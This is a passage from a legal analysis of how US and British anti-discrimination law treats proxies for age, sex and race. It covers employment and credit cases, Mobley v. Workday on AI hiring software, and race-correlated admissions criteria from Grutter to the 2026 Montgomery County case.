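The leading case is *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993). The company fired Walter Biggins, who was 62, a few weeks before he completed the ten years of service that would have entitled him to a pension. Long-serving workers tend to be older, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that years of service and age are distinct. A 33-year-old can have eleven years of service and a 60-year-old only one. Firing Biggins to avoid his pension would break the law on pensions, but would not by itself be age discrimination.

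Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added, however, that an employer discriminates by age if it singles out workers near their pensions because it assumes they are old. The same variable can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on why the employer chose it.

The year someone finished high school is much more closely tied to age than years of service is, because nearly all Americans who finish high school do so at about 18. A hiring model that rejected everyone who finished before 1995 would in effect reject everyone born before about 1977, and the employer would find it hard to explain what it wanted to learn from that year other than age.

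Even a rule with age built into it can survive an age discrimination claim. In *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. EEOC* (2008), a state pension plan gave extra years of credit to workers who became disabled before they qualified for a normal pension. Workers qualified at 55 with five years of service, or at any age after twenty years. A man who became disabled at 61 received no extra credit, but would have received some if he had been younger. The Court held, 5–4, that the plan treated him differently because of his pension status, not his age.

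An employer that uses age openly needs a bona fide occupational qualification (BFOQ). Western Air Lines made its flight engineers retire at 60. Federal rules then barred pilots from flying at that age, but did not cover flight engineers. In *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), the Supreme Court held that an employer may use age as a proxy for fitness only if the job qualification is reasonably necessary to the essence of its business, here safe transport. The employer must also show either that it had a factual basis for believing that all or substantially all people over the limit could not do the job safely, or that testing them individually was impossible or highly impractical. The airline lost because other airlines kept flight engineers past 60 and doctors could examine them individually.

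The second of those showings comes closest to Fagan's claim. The employer must use a medical test if one would identify unfit people as well as age does, but may use age, or an exact stand-in for it, if no such test exists. This rule applies only to jobs where age affects whether someone can do the essential work, so wanting to predict performance more accurately would not be enough.

Few automated systems could meet that standard. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant reportedly discovered this by submitting the same application twice with different birth dates.

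### Reasonable factors other than age

Most variables that track age, such as salary, experience or recent training, are partial proxies. An employer that uses one faces a disparate-impact claim at most, and the rules for age are more lenient toward employers than those for race and sex.

In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that workers can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, but it ruled against the police officers who had sued. The Mississippi city had given proportionately larger raises to officers with less than five years of service, to match what nearby forces paid new recruits. Most officers over forty had served longer and got smaller raises. The Court found that the officers had not identified a specific practice that caused the disparity, and that the city's reason was a reasonable factor other than age (RFOA). It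 acknowledged that the city might have had other reasonable ways to reach its goal. The business-necessity test asks whether an employer could reach its goals without a disparate impact, but "the reasonableness inquiry includes no such requirement".

Three years later, in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory*, the Court held that the employer must prove that the factors it used were reasonable. The laboratory had to cut staff, so its managers scored employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills and added points for years of service. Of the 31 people it laid off, 30 were at least forty. The Court also confirmed that the business-necessity test, including its inquiry into alternatives, does not apply in age cases.

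Suppose a software company ranks 1,000 applicants under forty and 1,000 over forty by how recently they finished a training course, and invites 300 of the younger group and 150 of the older to interview. With a skills test, it would find equally good programmers and invite 240 and 210. If the groups were men and women, the company would lose under Title VII for refusing to switch to the skills test. But because the groups differ in age, the company wins if it can show that recent training was a reasonable criterion.

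The skills test is still somewhat relevant. A 2012 EEOC regulation lists considerations that bear on reasonableness, including whether the employer assessed the effect on older workers and whether it took steps to reduce the harm. A company that knew about the skills test, could have used it at no cost, and ignored it would look less reasonable. A judge may weigh this, but an available alternative does not decide the case. Fagan's formula, under which lawfulness depends on alternatives, therefore fails for partial proxies for age, even though these are the easiest for an employer to defend.

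### Whether job applicants can sue: Mobley v. Workday

There is also disagreement about whether outside job applicants can bring age impact claims. The provision behind these claims forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that harm them because of age. In the Seventh Circuit's *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a job whose advertisement asked for three to seven years of experience. The company hired a 29-year-old who met but did not exceed the requirement, according to Justia's *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp* (2019). The court held that the provision protects employees and not outside applicants.

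The vote was 8–4. Foley & Lardner's *Plain Language vs. Purpose* (2019) describes a sharp split over method, in which Judge Michael Scudder relied on the law's wording and Judge David Hamilton, in dissent, on its purpose. The majority's best evidence is that Congress added "applicants for employment" to the matching provision of Title VII in 1972 but never did so for age. The best evidence on the other side is *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court applied the older, nearly identical Title VII wording to a company's requirements for new recruits as well as for transfers. In 2016, the Eleventh Circuit had ruled the same way as the Seventh in a case about a tobacco company whose recruiters were told to look for people two or three years out of college.

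Under the majority's reading, oddly, a 55-year-old employee seeking a promotion can challenge an experience cap for its disparate impact, but a 55-year-old outsider seeking the same job cannot. Outsiders can still sue for disparate treatment everywhere. In the states those two courts cover, an outside applicant rejected by a model therefore has to show that the employer used the variable because it tracked age, so it matters much more whether the variable is a near-perfect substitute for age.

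The question now matters most in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that screens job applications. According to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through it, and employers rejected him for all of them. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the impact claims proceed, on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action that people over forty could choose to join.

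Workday then argued that the age statute does not let applicants bring disparate impact claims, citing the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reported. She found that a 2017 decision of her own district court in favour of applicants did not rest on deference to the EEOC, so a recent Supreme Court ruling against such deference had not undermined it. She also found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive in its own right. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Workday's request for an immediate appeal failed because an appeal would not bring the case closer to an end. The Ninth Circuit may therefore not rule on the question for some time.

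The plaintiffs also have to prove that the software treated older people worse. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its features scored most of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the two sides exchanged do not record it. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

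Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from almost 500 that had not. That is weak evidence, since most applications for any job end in rejection or silence. The relevant comparison is between older and younger applicants where the features were on. The data don't include ages, so someone would have to estimate them, probably from graduation dates. The plaintiffs may therefore need a near-perfect substitute for age to prove their case.

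If the plaintiffs prove a gap, the court will apply two different tests to the same software. On the race and sex claims, which Lin has also allowed, they can win by showing that Workday or its customers refused a less discriminatory alternative. On the age claim, reliance on a reasonable factor other than age is a complete defense.

Some variables fall under several statutes at once. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says its tools consider only qualifications. A gap can also mean that a woman took time off to have a child, or that an older worker took a long time to find a new job after a layoff. The defence for using employment gaps would differ for each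 of the three groups.

### Age and sex in credit scoring

Lending law treats sex and age even more differently. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act explicitly allows lenders to use age in a credit score, so they don't need a proxy for it. The scoring system must be "demonstrably and statistically sound", which under Regulation B means that the lender built it from records of good and bad borrowers, validated it by accepted statistical methods, and rechecks it periodically. The system also may not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant (62 or older).

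Regulation B's definition of a negative value requires more than fairness to the average older borrower. Older applicants must receive at least as many points as the lender's records support, and at least as many as the most favoured younger group. Suppose a lender's records support the following points.

| Age | Points the records support | Points the lender may give |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0 | 0 |
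| 30–44 | 12 | 12 |
| 45–61 | 20 | 20 |
| 62 and over | 15 | At least 20 |

The lender may score a 25-year-old lower because she is young, even if she is a safe borrower, but it may not score a 70-year-old lower because he is old, even if 70-year-olds default more often than 50-year-olds. If the records supported 25 points for the oldest group, the lender would have to give that group 25. None of these rules depends on whether a less discriminatory model exists. Fagan is right that a lender may use an exact stand-in for age, but gives the wrong reason for why it is lawful.

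The same rule explains why the year of an applicant's last degree, which helped Upstart's model identify people over 62, deserved the monitor's attention. If the variable had been only a stand-in for age, Upstart could have used it to favour older borrowers but not to penalise them.

There is no such exception for sex. A lender may not score applicants by sex or by an exact stand-in for it, however well it predicts repayment. This holds even where women would benefit, as they would have on the lending platform that Coots and colleagues studied. Regulation B also forbids lenders to use statistics on how likely any group is to have children and lose income as a result.

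Recent changes have widened the difference. In April 2026, the CFPB removed the impact test from Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The same rule bars lenders from using sex, race, colour or national origin, but not age, to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that would otherwise struggle to get loans.

### Veterans, yarmulkes and pregnancy

Variables are seldom exact substitutes for sex or age, and judges have not settled how close a variable must come to count as one, though a percentage alone does not decide the question.

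Massachusetts used to rank every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran. In 1971 Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on an exam for a state job but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. She sued under the Constitution because Title VII exempts laws that give preference to veterans.

The Supreme Court ruled against her in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Legislators plainly knew that the preference would help men, but the Court held that a challenger must show that the state chose the policy "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. The justices thought the law was an unlikely way to favour men, because it also disadvantaged many of them. More than a quarter of the state's population were veterans. In a population of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with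 500 veterans, about 490 of the veterans would be men, but 510 men and 990 women would not get the preference.

*Feeney*, which Fagan cites, undercuts his view that knowing use of a near-perfect substitute amounts to disparate treatment. Massachusetts knew that its hiring preference for veterans favored men, and 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, but the state still won. Fagan's position is stronger where he adds that the variable must be superfluous, so that its only effect is to screen for the protected trait. A preference for veterans does not meet that condition because it has an obvious purpose of its own.

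Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar point in *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), in a passage Fagan quotes. If a government targets an activity that nobody has a sensible reason to dislike, and one group mostly or exclusively engages in it, judges can readily presume that the government means to harm that group. Scalia's example was that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." Many Jews never wear a yarmulke, so wearing one is a far from perfect substitute for being Jewish, but no one would tax it except to harm Jews.

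In the case itself, clinics had sued protesters who blocked their entrances, under a law that required hostility to a class of people. Only women have abortions, so having one indicates sex at least as reliably as wearing a yarmulke indicates being Jewish. The Court nevertheless rejected that claim, holding that people oppose abortion for reasons other than hostility to women. Together, the two examples suggest that judges give more weight to whether a variable has another plausible purpose than to how strongly it tracks the trait.

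A court can therefore use the coefficient-shift test. A variable that passes, like veteran status, has predictive value of its own. If the variable fails, as surname change did in the divorce example, the company will struggle to justify keeping it after learning the result. The more closely a variable tracks sex or age, the less evidence there is for testing it. With 490 male veterans and 10 female ones, a statistician can compare male veterans with other men, but can learn almost nothing about female veterans.

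Legislators can overrule judges on whether a proxy counts as sex, as Congress did with pregnancy. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a California disability insurance scheme that excluded normal pregnancies, reasoning that it divided people into pregnant women and everyone else, and that the second group included both sexes. In 1976 the Court applied the same reasoning to Title VII. Two years later Congress passed the Pregnancy Discrimination Act, which defines discrimination because of sex to include discrimination because of pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions. Under the Act, an employer whose model marks down pregnant applicants is using sex, although most women are not pregnant at any given time. *Geduldig* still governs claims under the Constitution, and the Court relied on its reasoning as recently as 2025.

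### A pension age in Britain

British judges have been stricter about exact substitutes. In 1985 Peter James and his wife, both 61, went swimming at a pool run by Eastleigh Borough Council. The council let people in free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so she got in free and he paid 75 pence. The council had not set the pension age, and it wanted only to help people who had retired.

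In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for James by three votes to two. The majority asked whether the council would have treated him the same way if he had been a woman, and found that it would not. Pension age was shorthand for 60 for a woman and 65 for a man, so the council had discriminated directly, regardless of its good motive. Among people aged 60 to 64, pension status always revealed a person's sex, but it revealed nothing about the sex of anyone younger or older.

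An American court would probably reach the same result on those facts, because *Manhart* used almost the same test. The two countries differ more over discrimination that a decision-maker inherits from someone else. The veterans' preference in *Feeney* also carried over an older sex rule, because federal law had for years capped the number of women in the armed forces. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the military's history of discrimination "is not on trial in this case". Eastleigh, in contrast, was held liable for using a distinction that Parliament had drawn.

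*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a program that an employee of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote in the 1980s to select applicants as consistently as possible with past decisions. To match those decisions, he gave women and non-white applicants negative weights. The Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated illegally, even though the program was well intentioned and only reproduced what the school's selectors were already doing.

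British law makes an exception for age. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer can defend even open age discrimination by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and a tribunal will usually ask whether the employer could have achieved that aim in a less discriminatory way. This is very nearly the rule Fagan describes, but American law gives employers and lenders no similar defence for age in general, and neither country has one for sex.

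## Narrow tailoring and race-correlated criteria in admissions

A lender that uses postcodes has to justify them because they correlate with race. For two decades, by contrast, judges asked American colleges that openly considered race why they could not use family income or class rank instead. Since the Supreme Court ended most uses of race in admissions in 2023, these partial proxies for race have become the main remaining way to change the racial mix of a class, and opponents now challenge them too.

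### From Grutter to Harvard

When a government or a federally funded college classifies people by race, strict scrutiny requires a compelling goal and narrowly tailored means. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court accepted student diversity as a compelling goal and let the University of Michigan's law school treat race as one factor in its review of each applicant. The school could not set quotas, run separate admissions tracks or assume that minority students all thought alike. It also had to seriously consider workable race-neutral alternatives, but it did not have to try every one or sacrifice its academic standards. The majority expected racial preferences to be unnecessary within 25 years.

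In 2013, the Supreme Court tightened the rule on race-neutral alternatives in *Fisher v. University of Texas*, a suit by a rejected white applicant. It held that judges could defer to a university's wish for diversity, but not to its opinion that it needed to consider race to achieve it. The university had to prove that no workable race-neutral method would bring the same educational benefits. Texas met that burden in 2016, by four votes to three. The Lawyers' Committee (2023), a civil rights group, describes the law before 2023 as allowing a college to consider race in reviewing individuals when it had no effective race-neutral alternative.

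In the Supreme Court case *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), Chief Justice John Roberts took "narrowly tailored" to mean "necessary", but he ruled against Harvard without going through the possible alternatives to using race. He found that Harvard's goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a judge to tell when the college had achieved them. He also found that the racial categories fitted those goals badly. "Asian" covered both East and South Asians, for instance, and no category covered Middle Eastern applicants. He added that a preference for some applicants penalizes others because places are limited, and that Harvard had set no date to stop using race.

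Outside admissions, the majority recognised only two goals that could justify racial classifications: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

A college may still consider an essay about how race affected an applicant's life if the essay shows a quality such as courage. Fagan explains that the college could not use race itself to predict courage, because that would assume members of one race are braver on average, which is a stereotype. The essay lets the college judge courage directly. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Dothard*, where it said an employer that needs strong workers could test their strength directly instead of requiring a minimum height.

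### Partial proxies as the alternative

When Fisher sued, Texas already had a race-neutral law that guaranteed university places to students near the top of their class at any Texas high school. Suppose a state has two high schools with 400 students each. One is 90 percent Black, the other is 90 percent white, and within each school class rank and test scores are unrelated to race. If the university takes the top 10 percent of each school, it admits 80 students, 40 of them Black. If it instead takes the 80 students with the highest test scores, and 70 of them attend the mostly white school, it admits only 16 Black students. The class-rank rule changes the result because high school is a strong proxy for race.

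In a lending case, plaintiffs look for variables less closely tied to race than the lender's. Under *Fisher*, however, an alternative with no connection to race would have been useless, because the university's goal was a racially diverse class. Family income, for example, could replace a racial preference only to the extent that it tracked race. Fagan's main proposal, that a decision tool is narrowly tailored when it has the least proxy power, would therefore have ruled out the alternatives that worked best.

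Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in 2016 that the basic purpose of the Texas plan was to raise minority enrolment. He quoted Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's earlier remark that "race consciousness, not blindness to race" drives such plans.

### What Harvard's simulations showed

At the Harvard trial, Richard Kahlenberg, an expert witness for the plaintiff, Students for Fair Admissions, presented four simulations of race-neutral alternatives. All four removed Harvard's racial preferences and its preferences for the children of graduates and staff and for applicants on the dean's and director's interest lists. One also removed the preference for recruited athletes. Each simulation gave a large boost to applicants from poor families, neighbourhoods or schools. One version divided the country into 33 clusters of neighbourhoods and took equal numbers from each.

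The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) compared these results with Harvard's existing policy and with estimates by the college's expert.

| Policy | African American share of class | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's existing policy | 14% | 12% of students from disadvantaged backgrounds |
| No preferences for race, athletes, graduates' or staff children, or interest lists, and no deferred admission | 5% | Hispanic share falls from 14% to 9% |
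| Kahlenberg's simulations | About 10% | Average SAT score falls by 53 to 71 points; in one simulation, 49% of students are from disadvantaged backgrounds |

Judge Allison Burroughs found that Harvard had proved it had no workable race-neutral alternative. In one of Kahlenberg's simulations, the share of admitted students with one of the top two marks fell by 13 to 26 percent on each of Harvard's ratings. More students would also have wanted to study engineering and fewer the humanities, so Harvard would have had to reorganise its teaching. Burroughs rejected the idea of taking the top student from every high school or postcode because there are far too many of them for Harvard to admit.

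Kahlenberg reads the same evidence differently and writes in *New Avenues for Diversity After Students for Fair Admissions* that Harvard could have created about as much racial diversity while keeping high academic standards. In the simulations, the combined share of African American, Hispanic and other students who were neither white nor Asian American rose, but the African American share fell by almost a third. His conclusion therefore depends on whether diversity means the combined share or the share of each group.

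Harvard won at trial even though it had the burden of proof, largely because the judge let it treat its academic ratings and its preferences for athletes and graduates' children as needs that any alternative had to meet. She said schools should decide the value of those preferences for themselves. Upstart took a similar position when it refused to accept even a small loss of accuracy.

Simulations can also mispredict how people will behave. Harvard dropped early admission for four years because it thought the programme favoured rich applicants. Some groups of Black and Hispanic applicants then became less likely to enrol, apparently because the strongest of them chose colleges that still offered early places. Harvard then brought the programme back. The Supreme Court never ruled on any of this evidence.

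### Whether the two tests do the same job

Narrow tailoring and disparate-impact rules both push an institution towards better means of reaching its goal, which is why Fagan argues that they "accomplish the same thing", but they have little else in common.

| | Narrow tailoring | Disparate impact in lending and hiring |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A racial classification, or a neutral rule adopted for a discriminatory purpose | A neutral practice with unequal results, whatever its purpose |
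| Goal required | Compelling | Legitimate, such as predicting repayment |
| Who deals with alternatives | The institution must prove that none would work | The plaintiff must show that one exists |
| What a better alternative reduces | The use of race | The gap in outcomes |

The last row matters most because narrow tailoring and the impact test can favour opposite policies. When Harvard's expert removed the preferences for race, athletes and the other favoured groups, the African American share of the class fell from 14 to 5 percent. Narrow tailoring is meant to encourage policies like this one, which does not use race at all. But a court applying the impact test would regard it as more discriminatory than the original policy, because it produces a larger gap in admission rates.

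Fagan's claim is also limited because narrow tailoring does not always apply. Under *Washington v. Davis*, a college that sets a minimum test score for academic reasons does not have to meet the narrow tailoring requirement, even if the minimum excludes more Black applicants than white ones. Fagan's view that universities will have to minimise their use of partial proxies is therefore a proposal, not a description of constitutional law. He also acknowledges that the choice of means is irrelevant when the goal is unlawful. Since 2023, most uses of race in admissions have had an unlawful goal.

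### A high school that reveals race

A neutral variable can put a college at legal risk if the college knows that it stands in for race. In Fagan's example, a college's model uses test scores, grades, advanced courses and high school to find the applicants who will do best academically. For the 20 percent of applicants who attended segregated schools, the high school reveals their race. Fagan thinks the college is at risk once it learns this, because high school either acts as a racial plus or minus in decisions about those applicants or affects none of those decisions, in which case the college has no reason to use it. A separate model for those applicants would not help, because sorting people by a near-perfect substitute for race is probably disparate treatment too.

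Fagan then considers a much smaller group, in which only 100 of 40,000 applicants (0.25 percent) attended segregated schools and the college says that running two models would cost too much. He believes a court would probably still forbid the variable, because places are limited and a decision about one applicant affects the others.

The size of the group should not decide the matter. Suppose considering high school changes the decision for 10 of the 100 applicants, so that roughly 10 of the other 39,900 gain or lose a place. If the college rejected even one person because of race, that person would have a claim. But a small group makes it more believable that nobody at the college noticed the connection between high school and race, and it does not show that the college was using high school to sort people by race.

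Fagan's dilemma also leaves out the possibility that an applicant's high school predicts something that race does not. Suppose the college looks up the average first-year grades of past students with the same test scores and school grades. It might find either of these patterns.

| Past students | High school adds information | High school only reveals race |
|---|---|---|
| From an all-Black high school | 3.2 | 2.8 |
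| Black students from mixed high schools | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| White students from mixed high schools | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the middle column, the all-Black school prepared its students better than their scores suggest, and race predicts nothing, so the college would have a good academic reason to give those applicants credit for their school. In the right-hand column, the school predicts lower grades only because race does. If the college saw those figures and kept marking down applicants from the school, it would be using race knowingly.

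Fagan's argument that knowingly using a superfluous proxy is intentional discrimination is persuasive for the right-hand column, where the high school variable only screens for race. A variable in the middle column serves a separate purpose, as the veterans' preference did in *Feeney*.

The college may not be able to tell which column it is in. If only 100 people a year apply from segregated schools, few will enrol, and their grades will provide little evidence. The college could instead replace the name of the high school with characteristics that schools of different racial make-up may share, such as the advanced courses they offer.

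### Choosing a neutral rule for its racial effect

Suppose three school boards adopt the same preference for children from poor families. The first wants to help poor children and expects that more Black and Hispanic children will get in. The second chose the preference to admit more Black and Hispanic children. The third chose it to admit fewer Asian American children. *Feeney* protects the first board, while the third board's policy has to survive strict scrutiny. Lawyers disagree about the second.

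Sonja Starr's *The Magnet School Wars and the Future of Colorblindness* (2024) and Deborah Hellman's *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (2024) argue that a school board may lawfully choose race-neutral admissions criteria for their effect on diversity. The best argument for this view comes from *Grutter* and *Fisher*, in which the Supreme Court told universities to look for neutral ways of achieving diversity before they used race. That instruction makes little sense if choosing a neutral method for its effect on diversity is as suspect as using race. At the Harvard trial, Students for Fair Admissions' own expert recommended such methods partly for the racial diversity they would produce.

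Fagan and Hellman both discuss a pilot who bombs a weapons factory knowing that 100 civilians nearby will die, and another who kills 100 civilians on purpose. A school board that wants more Black pupils could likewise say that it foresaw fewer places for other children but did not aim for that. Fagan thinks the motive should not matter and that lawmakers should look for a method that harms fewer people. That may be good policy, but under the Constitution the purpose of a neutral rule determines which standard a judge applies.

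Opponents rely on a line Roberts quoted from an 1867 case, that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". They also argue that admissions are zero-sum, so a board that wants a larger share for some groups must want a smaller share for others.

The Justice Department largely agrees with them. Its July 2025 guidance for recipients of federal funds treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an institution chose it because it correlates with race or to give a racial group an advantage. One example is recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial make-up. The guidance does not bind judges. It goes further than the department's older manual, which Fagan quotes, and which used *Feeney*'s test of whether the institution acted because of the harm to a group.

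The zero-sum argument shows that some children lose places, but it doesn't show that the board wanted them to. The argument is much stronger when officials set a target share for each group, because they can then meet the target only by limiting how many children they admit from some groups.

### Thomas Jefferson High School and the Boston exam schools

Courts have mostly avoided that disagreement by asking whether the policy harmed the group challenging it at all. In 2020 the school board in Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the entrance test for Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology. It reserved places for the strongest pupils at each middle school and gave extra credit for circumstances such as poverty. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73 to 54 percent. Coalition for TJ, a group of parents, sued. In February 2022 a federal judge ruled for them, finding from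 officials' emails and texts that the board had meant to change the school's racial make-up at the expense of Asian Americans.

The Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling in May 2023. Asian Americans made up about 49 percent of applicants and received 54 percent of offers, so they were still doing better than average. The majority also held that the parents could not prove a discriminatory purpose. Judge Allison Rushing dissented, objecting that governments could now act on openly racial motives as long as the group they targeted did no worse than others. The Coalition for TJ's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2023) asked the Supreme Court to review the case, but the Court declined in February 2024. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote in dissent that the Fourth Circuit's test "licenses official actors to discriminate against any racial group with impunity" if the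 group keeps outperforming others.

The Boston case had stronger evidence of hostility. The city's School Committee changed admissions to three selective schools, and a parents' group sued on behalf of white and Asian American families. The committee's chairperson had mocked Asian names at a public hearing. A federal judge found that three of the seven members had some form of racial animus and that the committee had chosen the plan for its effect on racial demographics. The First Circuit still ruled for the city in December 2023, because white and Asian American pupils remained overrepresented. The Supreme Court also declined to hear this case, in December 2024, over another dissent by Alito and Thomas. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the refusal but shared some of their concerns.

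To illustrate the dispute, suppose 1,000 children apply for 100 places, and 300 of them are Asian American. The Asian American applicants win 50 places under the old exam and 35 under a new rule.

- Measured against the applicant pool, they have suffered no harm. They are 30 percent of applicants and receive 35 percent of the offers.
- Measured against the old policy, they have lost 15 places.

The applicant-pool test can miss deliberate discrimination. A board that wanted fewer Asian American pupils, and said so in writing, could cut their number to 30 and still pass. Comparing outcomes with those under the old policy has the opposite fault because it treats past results as an entitlement. If a school stopped favouring the children of former pupils, most of whom were white, the change would count as a harm to white applicants.

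Two other appeals courts look at what happened to individuals. New York City reserved about a fifth of the places at its specialised high schools for a programme that some Asian American pupils could not enter because of the schools they attended. In some years the number of Asian Americans admitted rose anyway. The Second Circuit held in 2024 that this did not defeat the lawsuit, because a policy that excludes individuals for racial reasons can be unlawful even if the group's total does not fall. The Third Circuit took a similar view in 2026 in a case about Philadelphia's selective schools.

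This seems the better approach. If the Constitution protects individuals, a rejected child's claim should not depend on how many others of the same race got in. Overall numbers are still useful evidence, since discrimination against a group would usually worsen its results.

### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide a case about race-correlated admissions criteria at four selective "magnet" middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Asian Americans held almost half the places by 2013–14, according to the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) filed by the Association for Education Fairness, a parents' group. In 2016 a consulting firm told the county that its admissions showed significant racial disparities and needed to change.

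In 2017 the county began screening every pupil instead of waiting for parents to apply. The new system compared each child's test score with those of children at schools with similar levels of poverty, and considered whether the child already had enough able classmates to fill an advanced class at the local school. Asian Americans made up 45.6 percent of the pupils invited to the magnet school in Takoma Park in the three years before the change and 31.5 percent in the three years after. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, explains that Asian American pupils were concentrated in affluent, high-performing schools. School poverty was therefore a partial proxy for race.

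The parents sued in September 2020, and a year later a federal judge let the case proceed because their claim of a discriminatory motive was plausible. By then the county had replaced the system with a lottery, because the pandemic had made the usual in-person exam impractical. To enter, children had to meet certain academic standards, including a test score at or above the 85th percentile among pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. For the science magnet schools, this put the mathematics cutoff at the 93rd percentile of the whole district for children at the richest schools and the 60th for those at the poorest.

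The parents amended their complaint to challenge the lottery and lost in 2022. The judge noted that Asian Americans made up a larger share of admitted pupils than of applicants, and that nothing in the complaint suggested the county had adopted the lottery to discriminate. In February 2026, the Fourth Circuit affirmed in an unpublished opinion, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, because its *Coalition for TJ* ruling required a showing of harm that the parents admitted they could not make.

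The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) urged the justices not to take the case. It pointed out that Asian Americans' share of admissions rose at two of the four schools in the lottery's first year, though it fell at the other two. Different officials had designed the lottery and had recommended it before the parents sued. Pupils who qualify but do not get a magnet place receive advanced teaching at their local schools. The board also argued that the four appeals courts disagree less than the parents claim, because all four require proof of both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect.

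That is a fair reading of the rulings, and the justices seem to have taken account of it. The parents had asked whether they must show a disparate impact before a judge may consider evidence of intent. The Supreme Court's docket in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) lists a narrower question, which is whether challengers to a neutral admissions policy must show that it harmed their group as a whole, judged by the group's share of the applicants. The parents' opening brief is due on 10 December 2026 and the board's on 19 January 2027.

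A victory for the parents would not make the lottery unlawful, because they would still have to show that the county chose it for a discriminatory purpose. The Poverty & Race Research Action Council (PRRAC, 2026), a civil rights group, notes that a lower court could still uphold the policy, but worries that the justices may go beyond the question before them.

Proving a racial motive may be difficult. In *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), the Supreme Court found that people challenging the end of temporary protection for Haitians were unlikely to prove one, despite officials' insulting remarks about Haiti, because the government had a strong race-neutral explanation. Montgomery County cites the pandemic, which explains why it dropped the exam but not why it required a higher score at richer schools. The county could defend that rule with evidence that children from poor schools do as well in the magnet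 programmes as higher-scoring children from rich ones. The parents' petition and the board's answer contain no such comparison.

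## Whether a search that uses race data is itself discrimination

A lender that searches for a less discriminatory model is in much the same position as a school board that chooses an admissions rule for its racial effect. The lender needs data on race to measure the gap between Black and white applicants, and if it then adopts the model with the smaller gap, race has influenced its choice. It risks a disparate treatment claim if it adopts that model, but it risks a disparate impact claim if it ignores the gap.

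Salem and colleagues call the employer's version of this problem a "hiring paradox" and give Microsoft as an example. In 2020 the company set a goal of doubling the number of its Black managers and senior staff in the United States by 2025, and a Labor Department office wrote to it with concerns that the plan might discriminate by race. In September 2020 the same office announced that Microsoft would pay $3 million over hiring disparities that disadvantaged Asian applicants.

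### Four uses of race data

Suppose a bank knows the race of everyone who applied for a loan last year and is using those records to build a model. It could use the race data in four ways.

| Use | What the race data can change | Does the finished model read an applicant's race? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a finished model | Nothing, unless the bank acts on the result | No |
| Choosing between finished models | Which model the bank adopts | No |
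| Training with a disparity penalty | The weight the model gives each variable | No |
| Reading race at decision time | Each applicant's score | Yes |

Auditing is legally the safest use of race data. The law professor Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), cites a 2000 ruling in which a federal judge in Texas rejected a challenge to the census questions about race, on the ground that collecting information differs from using it to classify people. Even her main opponent, Jason Bent, accepts in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that an employer may stop using an algorithm it finds to be biased.

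A model that uses race at decision time is the hardest to defend. If changing the race on someone's file would change the decision, the model has treated that person differently because of race. Title VII also specifically forbids employers to adjust scores on "employment related tests", or use different cutoffs, by race or sex. Congress added this ban in 1991. In the 1980s the Labor Department had ranked people who took its General Aptitude Test Battery only against others of their own race, so a raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. Bent argues that a model that reads résumés is not an "employment related test", but the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply to it.

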